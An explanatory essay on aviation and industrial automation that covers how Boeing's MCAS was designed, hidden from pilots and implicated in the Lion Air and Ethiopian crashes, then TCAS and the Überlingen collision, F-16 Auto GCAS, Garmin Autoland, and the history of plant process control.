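Regulators accept a lone pilot in some smaller aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people. On September 25, 2026, however, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation business jets, which normally require two pilots. The decision ended a 40-year practice and affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski,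 2026) reports that the FAA had found "widespread non-compliance" with the training exemptions. An AI-generated summary attached to that article puts the accident rate of single-pilot flights at twice that of two-pilot flights. Poor training may explain some of the difference, but the FAA had accepted special training as the safeguard in place of a second pilot.

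## Boeing's MCAS: automation that pilots were not told about

Airlines keep two pilots in the cockpit partly to deal with faults the designers did not foresee. To do that, they need to know what the aircraft can do by itself. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual except for an entry in the list of abbreviations. MCAS played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

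### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the next month. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. Updating the 737 was faster than designing a new aircraft, and airlines could keep using pilots who already flew it.

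The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. When the nose is high, the engine casings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose further, so the pilot needs less force on the control column to keep pulling up as the aircraft nears a stall. Certification rules don't allow the force to drop in this way, because a pilot should be able to feel a stall approaching.

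Boeing's solution, MCAS, pushed the nose down by tilting the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged panels at the stabiliser's rear edge, and adjust the angle of the whole stabiliser (the *trim*) to relieve the force on the control column.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Two vanes on the fuselage measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of these sensors at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle. Because the cycle could repeat, The Seattle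 Times concluded that MCAS effectively had unlimited power.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) describes switches in the column that stop electric trim when the pilot pulls the other way. Boeing bypassed these switches for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to flip the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to adjust the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

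### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016, test flights showed that the column also felt too light near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser had to move further, and engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, since a slow stall doesn't produce high g-forces. Each change made engineering sense, but together they let one sensor trigger a movement four times as large. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still listed the old limit of 0.6 degrees.

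Boeing had also rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure because it expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it. It followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. With the major rating, Boeing could justify using a single sensor.

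The rating made the pilots part of the safety system. Suppose MCAS activated by mistake as often as the major category allows, and the aircraft crashed whenever the crew failed to stop it. If *q* is the share of false activations that crews handle correctly, keeping such crashes to one in a billion flight hours requires

10⁻⁵ × (1 − *q*) ≤ 10⁻⁹

so crews could fail at most once in 10,000 cases. In service, MCAS is known to have activated because of a faulty sensor on three flights, and two of the three crews lost the aircraft.

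Boeing had evidence that its assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session examined by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". When Boeing tested pilots' responses for the hazard rating, it simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. The same sensor fed the stall warning and helped the computers correct the speed and altitude displays. A broken vane was therefore a common-cause failure, because it could start MCAS and also distract the pilots, who were the safeguard, with false warnings while they tried to work out what was wrong.

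### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted 737 pilots to qualify on the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator training, which would save airlines money and make the aircraft easier to sell. In its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing reportedly promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order included 150 MAX jets, so the discount could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

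This goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 meeting contain a warning that presenting it as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. Staff planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the 737's existing trim system. Boeing also rejected a cockpit light that would have alerted pilots when MCAS failed.

On March 30, 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual and the training course, writing that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA group that set training requirements agreed, without knowing that Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds. That November, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator, Forkner told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not correct the record. Prosecutors later charged him with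 fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing argued that it could leave MCAS out of the manual because a manual cannot explain every line of software and pilots already trained for a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault in which the stabiliser moves without a command. The same pair of cutout switches would stop a false MCAS activation, so Boeing thought pilots did not need to know the cause. But pilots learned to expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously, while MCAS stopped when they trimmed against it and started again five seconds later. A crew that didn't know about MCAS could easily think it had corrected the problem.

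In 2017 Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, but Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. The training might not have covered MCAS, because its designers would have worked from a manual that barely mentioned the system.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but the company pays them and controls their careers.

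After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), criticized both Boeing and the FAA. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and it found evidence of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who held FAA authority. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that the FAA therefore knew too little to judge which parts of the work it could safely leave to Boeing.

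In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported experiencing potential undue pressure.

The House committee's Democratic staff went further and accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it served the industry it was supposed to oversee. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel, which had no stake in that political dispute, had already reached similar conclusions about pressure on staff and the FAA's poor knowledge of MCAS.

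### Lion Air 610

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX that had been showing speed and altitude faults. The refurbished replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the check after installation did not reveal the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the faulty sensor set off MCAS. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They flew the rest of the way with manual trim. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreements in the speed and altitude displays, but not that the crew had used the switches or that the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, had activated.

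The aircraft took off again at about 6:20 the next morning with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays soon showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked an air traffic controller how high the aircraft was.

At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and the stabiliser began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back, and the crew extended the flaps again, which soon stopped MCAS. The captain had already asked for the steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer could not find the checklist until 6:25:17. Ten seconds later the flaps were up again and MCAS started again.

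Over the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed it up again. He kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer read the airspeed checklist and answered the controllers. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. At 6:28 they called for an engineer who was travelling in the cabin.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The captain had usually trimmed for five or six seconds at a time, but the first officer mostly used shorter bursts. Between 6:31:00 and 6:31:48, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 23 seconds in total, while the first officer moved it back for ten. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force when he last trimmed, but the elevators could not overcome the stabiliser. The recording ended at 6:31:54 as the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

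### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a false nose-down trim to the flight manual. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that Ethiopian Airlines had added both the instructions and a Boeing bulletin. The bulletin described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches, but it did not name MCAS. Boeing identified the system in a separate message to airlines a few days later.

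In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa at 8:38 am. Just after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The stick shaker started, and the captain's instruments showed the wrong speed and altitude. He engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute. The flaps had just retracted, so MCAS could activate.

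The flight recorder shows the struggle over the stabiliser. Lower numbers mean that it was pushing the nose down harder.

| Local time | What happened | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | MCAS ran for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 8:40:14 | The captain trimmed up for about 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS ran for about 7 seconds | 2.3 to 0.4 |
| 8:40:28 | The captain trimmed up for 9 seconds | 0.4 to 2.3 |
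| About 8:40:38 | The crew used the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS sent another command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 8:43:11 | With electric power restored, the crew trimmed up twice, briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS ran for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 8:43:44 | The recording ended | About 1 |

The first officer had suggested the cutout switches, and they stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But when the crew used them, the stabiliser was still well below 4.6, its setting before MCAS first moved it, and both pilots had to pull hard to keep the nose up. The engines remained near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Higher speed puts more force on the stabiliser and makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn. When the first officer tried to trim by hand, he reported that it was not working.

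After two and a half minutes of pulling with an average force of 94 pounds, the crew apparently turned the electric trim back on. They trimmed the nose up only briefly, and MCAS activated for the last time. The aircraft hit the ground with its nose more than 40 degrees down.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain first used electric trim 11 seconds after the stabiliser started to move, and the Ethiopian captain did so after 14 seconds, although he was already pulling on the column. The Lion Air crew never used the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew took about 38 seconds to use them. These delays are unsurprising given how many alarms the crews faced at once.

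### How much the crews and maintenance contributed

Indonesia's investigators identified nine factors in the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their view that Boeing was the catalyst but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators also believed the airline should have investigated the aircraft's previous flight as a serious incident (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that photographs supposedly showing the installation of the replacement sensor were of a different aircraft, and that the FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor.

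The crew also made mistakes. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the first officer had difficulty finding the checklist, and that instructors had noticed similar weaknesses in training. BloombergQuint's *On Malfunctioning Max, Captain Had the Flu and Copilot Was a Sub* reports that the first officer had not expected to work that day and said he had been woken at 4 am, and that the captain said he had flu. The captain may not have realised how much difference his trimming was making, and he handed over control without explaining what he had been doing.

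Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report gave the false MCAS activations as the only probable cause. American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments, according to Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected to the report's "insufficient attention" to human performance. It restated the complaint in a second set of comments (NTSB, 2023). The aircraft would have been much easier to control if the crew had flown slower and applied more nose-up trim before using the cutout switches.

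Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. According to DW, even the Indonesian investigators accepted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, although those assumptions proved wrong. This fairly answers the charge that Boeing invented an absurd standard for this aircraft. It doesn't excuse leaving MCAS out of the manual, and the guidelines did not require Boeing to rely on one sensor when the aircraft already carried two.

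The flight before Lion Air 610 is the best evidence that a crew could survive the fault, but that crew had help from a third pilot, who wasn't flying the aircraft and could watch the trim wheel. Boeing's safety case assumed a crew of two, and no two-pilot crew that faced the fault landed safely without such help. Airlines employ average pilots, who are sometimes tired or distracted, so a safeguard should work for them too.

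Boeing's hazard assessment relied on pilots to counter a faulty MCAS, but the company withheld the knowledge they needed to do so. The Lion Air pilots were nominally on the loop and had switches that could stop the system, but nobody had told them it existed. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, they had some control without enough understanding. Withheld knowledge is a weaker explanation for the Ethiopian crash, because that crew had received the new instructions and followed part of them. Telling pilots about a dangerous system may therefore not be enough when they have less than a minute to apply what they have learned.

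Boeing's financial penalty came only after the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. That was over 100 times what the promised discount would have cost on Southwest's first order. Like Knight Capital, Boeing stood to lose a great deal and still failed to buy a cheap safeguard. Knight had overlooked its risk, but Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant.

### The redesign

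Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the training. The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) lists are the single sensor and the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but this is not necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Switching off this one function is therefore safe, even in flight, and the designers could have relied on this from the start. On both accident flights the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the new check would have prevented every false activation.

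The new software also activates MCAS only once each time the angle of attack rises steeply. Boeing's response to the Indonesian report explained that the software limits how far MCAS moves the stabiliser, so a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The two flight control computers check each other for other faults that could move the stabiliser. Boeing also fixed the alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree. It should have been standard, but a software error had made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

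Pilots must now learn about MCAS and practise in a simulator before they fly the MAX. Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020, reversing the policy that had shaped the programme for almost a decade. Pilots are better informed, but the main protection against a broken sensor is now a computer that compares sensor readings. Boeing added this check after two crashes, while regulators were keeping the aircraft grounded.

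### The law and the courts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and to update that information when the design changes. It also requires the FAA to review its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Manufacturers can still have their own employees approve certification work, but the FAA must approve those employees, and the act introduces penalties for managers who interfere with them.

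The act also set a two-year deadline, after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The 737 does not have one. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still uncertified at the deadline, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In return, it required Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, and to retrofit both to existing MAX aircraft. At the start of 2026, the FAA had still not certified either version.

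The criminal case against Boeing took almost five years. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the two sides reached another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, that avoided a conviction. The judge doubted that it served the public interest but concluded that he had no power to stop it. He dismissed the case that November, and some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene.

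In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 and did not blame the pilots or the airline. It settled most of the claims. In the first case to reach a verdict, a Chicago jury awarded one passenger's family more than $28 million in November 2025.

In 2019, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It gave part of that authority back in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching the production line.

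## Automation designed to overrule the pilot: collision avoidance and emergency landing

MCAS could override pilots who did not know it existed, but other aviation systems take authority from people openly. The F-16 fighter can pull itself out of a dive, a device on airliners gives instructions that take priority over an air traffic controller's, and some small aircraft can land themselves when the pilot can't.

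### Why fighter pilots needed more than a warning

A pilot who loses track of which way is up, or faints in a tight turn, can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that such accidents accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years and were the leading cause of death in its fighters.

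The Air Force first tried warnings, which had to sound early enough for the pilot to notice and pull up. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 420 feet every second, so if the pilot needs three seconds to react, the warning must sound nearly 1,300 feet higher than an automatic recovery would need to start. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so they got many needless warnings and learned to ignore them. Overloaded or unconscious pilots missed the real ones. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots were no less likely to fly into the ground.

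The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It finds the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map and scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground. If the recovery path touches the ground in this view, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and quickly returns control to the pilot. Because the system tests the recovery path and not the current one, a pilot can dive at a mountain without triggering it as long as the recovery path stays clear of the ground.

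The designers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might break either of the first two rules, the system stays inactive. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that collision prevention comes last because pilots switch off equipment that keeps interfering, and then lose its protection. A needless pull-up can also disorient the pilot.

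Engineers therefore worked hard to prevent nuisance activations. They developed their criteria partly with a version of the recovery that pilots triggered themselves, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. The system goes on standby when the landing gear is down. Several operators later asked for protection during landing too, but a study found a significant risk of needless recoveries. Separate software monitors the system's components and determines whether a recovery is safe to attempt. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

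The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, and some of those pilots might have recovered unaided. In one clear case, a pilot lost consciousness during a training flight in May 2016, and the system detected an imminent crash and rolled the jet upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

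### How TCAS gives two crews matching orders

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It also measures their distance and closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time left. Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 7.1 / 710 = 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds.

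At cruising altitude, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic about 48 seconds before a possible collision. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed order such as "climb, climb". One aircraft must climb and the other descend, and the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, explains how their computers coordinate this. Usually one computer detects the threat first. If it selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message that means "do not pass above". The second computer must check for such a message before selecting a direction, so it selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses.

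On most aircraft the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and starts flying the manoeuvre by hand within five seconds. The computer makes the decision and a person carries it out, which is the reverse of per-action approval.

### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching at right angles over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was handling them from one workstation and a delayed Airbus from another while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled Zurich's visual collision alert and direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

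BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | Level flight |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain soon complies |
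| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

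The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If the Tupolev had descended to 35,000 feet as the controller asked and the Boeing had stayed level, they would have passed 1,000 feet apart. The investigators, quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, concluded that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and international procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev crew had trained on TCAS, but not in a simulator.

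This was a known danger. In the month of the crash, Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described a Boeing 737 crew that had kept following a controller's instruction after TCAS issued a resolution advisory (RA) to climb. The bulletin advised crews to "Follow the RA!"

### Why crews must now follow the machine

International aviation rules changed in November 2003 to give TCAS priority, according to MiGFlug. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the UK CAA's current version, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

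TCAS gets priority partly because it has better information. It updates its estimate every second, while the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS also coordinates with the other aircraft, while the controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. FlightGlobal reports safety advice to follow TCAS even when the pilot can see another aircraft, because that aircraft might not be the one that triggered the warning.

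A crew required to obey TCAS cannot correct its mistakes, and it does make them, because it depends on the altitude the other aircraft reports and on how both crews respond. According to the FAA's booklet on the system, TCAS will cause some near-collisions, but the total number is less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. A pilot's veto is useful only if the pilot is likely to have information the computer lacks, which is rarely the case with 35 seconds left. Disobedience is also especially dangerous here because each crew is relying on the other to do its part.

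The crash also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The software could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart eight seconds before the collision, so TCAS never reversed its advisories. A later version allows reversals in more of these cases.

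In a similar conflict described by Eurocontrol (2007), a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb while TCAS told it to descend. Both crews followed TCAS and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. But crews do not always follow the rule. In 2011 two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally after one crew abandoned its TCAS advisory and followed the controller, according to an Aviation Herald article reposted by Squawk7777 (2013). Some Airbus autopilots can now fly the advisory themselves, which gives crews one less chance to disobey it.

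### Emergency autoland

Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, introduced Autoland in 2019, and the FAA first certified it in 2020. It is now in more than 1,700 aircraft, according to King Air Magazine. A person on board can activate it, or it can take over by itself if the pilot stops responding, for example from lack of oxygen.

Autoland selects an airport and runway, and uses a synthetic voice to declare an emergency and announce the destination over the radio. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

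Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 pm and landed near Denver a little over half an hour later, according to Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*. Early reports said that the pilot had become incapacitated, which is what the system's synthetic voice had announced. The operator later said that both pilots had been conscious throughout, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* was updated to describe the activation as a conscious decision by the crew.

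The fullest account, in heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, is that the cabin suddenly lost pressure, Autoland engaged by itself, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on. The aircraft's next flight fits this account. It flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for a crew to breathe without a pressurised cabin (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

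The landing shows that the whole sequence works outside tests, but two capable pilots were watching and could have taken over. Autoland has not yet landed an aircraft in a real emergency with nobody on board able to fly it. The false announcement is also a concern because controllers had to plan around it.

### What MCAS lacked

Pilots know that these systems exist and what they do, whereas Boeing kept MCAS out of the manual. The Überlingen collision shows that pilots also need to know which instruction to follow when a machine's conflicts with a person's.

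TCAS, Auto GCAS and Autoland are meant to intervene only when little time remains or the pilot may be unable to fly. MCAS was also meant for rare situations, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly in normal flight. Auto GCAS has monitors that can keep it from acting on bad data, and TCAS works independently of the air traffic controller whose mistakes it is meant to catch. If either system does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than without it. Autoland has a harder task because switching off doesn't help when nobody else can fly the plane.

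People's power to override a machine should depend on what they know and who else is affected. An F-16 pilot who cancels a recovery mainly risks their own aircraft, and the King Air pilots could judge whether they were fit to fly. But a crew that acts against a TCAS instruction can collide with another aircraft that is following its own.

Auto GCAS and TCAS also had long trials. Engineers first built an automatic recovery system for a research F-16 in the mid-1980s, almost three decades before the Air Force fielded one. Piedmont Airlines flew TCAS for about 900 hours in 1982 with the display hidden from the pilots, so observers could see what instructions the pilots would have received. Three airlines then flew later equipment for about 5,700 more hours, and engineers used the results to improve the software.

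### Who wanted these systems

TCAS and Auto GCAS were developed to improve safety rather than to cut labour costs, and neither removed anyone from the cockpit. Work on airliner collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The FAA and the airlines rejected early designs because they would have given too many false alarms near busy airports. Congress required TCAS after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and airliners with more than 30 seats had to have it by the end of 1993.

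The US Air Force pays for its own lost fighters, so it had a strong financial reason to want Auto GCAS. Griffin and colleagues estimated that fitting the system to older F-16s would pay for itself in 2.5 to 5.5 years. But General Hoffman, quoted by Air Force Materiel Command, described it as a case of getting "perhaps an unwilling customer" to accept technology with a proven return. Engineers had demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, when the hardware it needed was still too expensive. Three years later, a pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 without it, and the commander of a test squadron told Air Force Reserve Command that the system could have saved them. Serious work on an operational version began only in 2007, after fleet upgrades made the system cheaper and the Pentagon ordered a cut in accidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

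Autoland spread even though no law required it. Many of its buyers fly their own aircraft, often with family on board, so they bear much of the loss if the pilot collapses. A single-pilot airliner would need a similar system, so the technology could eventually also help airlines cut labour costs.

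## Refineries and chemical plants: from hand valves to one operator at a console

Collision avoidance and Autoland take over an aircraft for a few minutes at most. In refineries and chemical plants, machines have made most routine adjustments day and night for decades, while fewer people have come to watch more equipment.

### One tank and one valve

Suppose a process draws liquid from a tank, and the level should stay at 2 metres. A worker controlling the level by hand reads a gauge, opens the inlet valve a little if the level is low or closes it a little if the level is high, and then checks the gauge again. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the result of each action guides the next. The target of 2 metres is the *set point*.

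An automatic controller does the same job with a sensor, a rule and a powered valve. The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the error. Say the valve lets in 10 litres a second when it is half open, and the controller opens it by another 2 percentage points for every centimetre the level is low. If the process starts to draw 12 litres a second, the valve must be 60 percent open to keep up, but the rule holds it there only while the level is 5 centimetres low. To remove this lasting error, the controller also adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. A third term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps oscillation. If *e* is the error, the full rule is

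valve opening = 50% + *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Engineers choose the three constants to suit the tank. They call the rule PID control, for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces the method to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky. The company notes that PID control struggles when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often, and that people then have to take over.

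### From the valve to the console

Early plant workers walked between gauges and valves, adjusting the valves by hand. From about the 1930s, pneumatic controllers adjusted the valves automatically, using bellows, springs and compressed air, and thin tubes carried the air-pressure signals. Plants later ran these tubes to long panels in central control rooms, so one person could watch equipment that several had tended on foot.

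In 1975 Honeywell and Yokogawa each launched a *distributed control system*, which divides a plant's control loops among many small computers and displays all the loops on shared screens. If one computer fails, it affects only part of the plant. The computers that keep a plant running at its set points are its *basic process control system*.

The next step automated the choice of set points. *Advanced process control* uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how, say, the temperature, pressure and purity in a column will respond to changes in several set points at once. Every minute or so, it looks for the cheapest sequence of changes that keeps every prediction within its limits. It carries out the first step of that sequence, then recalculates from new measurements.

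Steadier control saves money because it lets a plant run closer to its limits. Suppose a customer accepts no more than 1 percent impurity. If the impurity swings by 0.3 points either way, the plant must aim for 0.7 percent. If better control cuts the swings to 0.1 points, the plant can aim for 0.9 percent and use less steam on purification. Companies therefore had a reason to automate even where it didn't cut wage costs.

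Replacing pneumatic panels with screens also saved wages. Each controller on a panel took up wall space, and the operator had to be close enough to read it, so one person typically looked after a few dozen control loops. With screens, a console operator today may look after several hundred loops across two or more process units.

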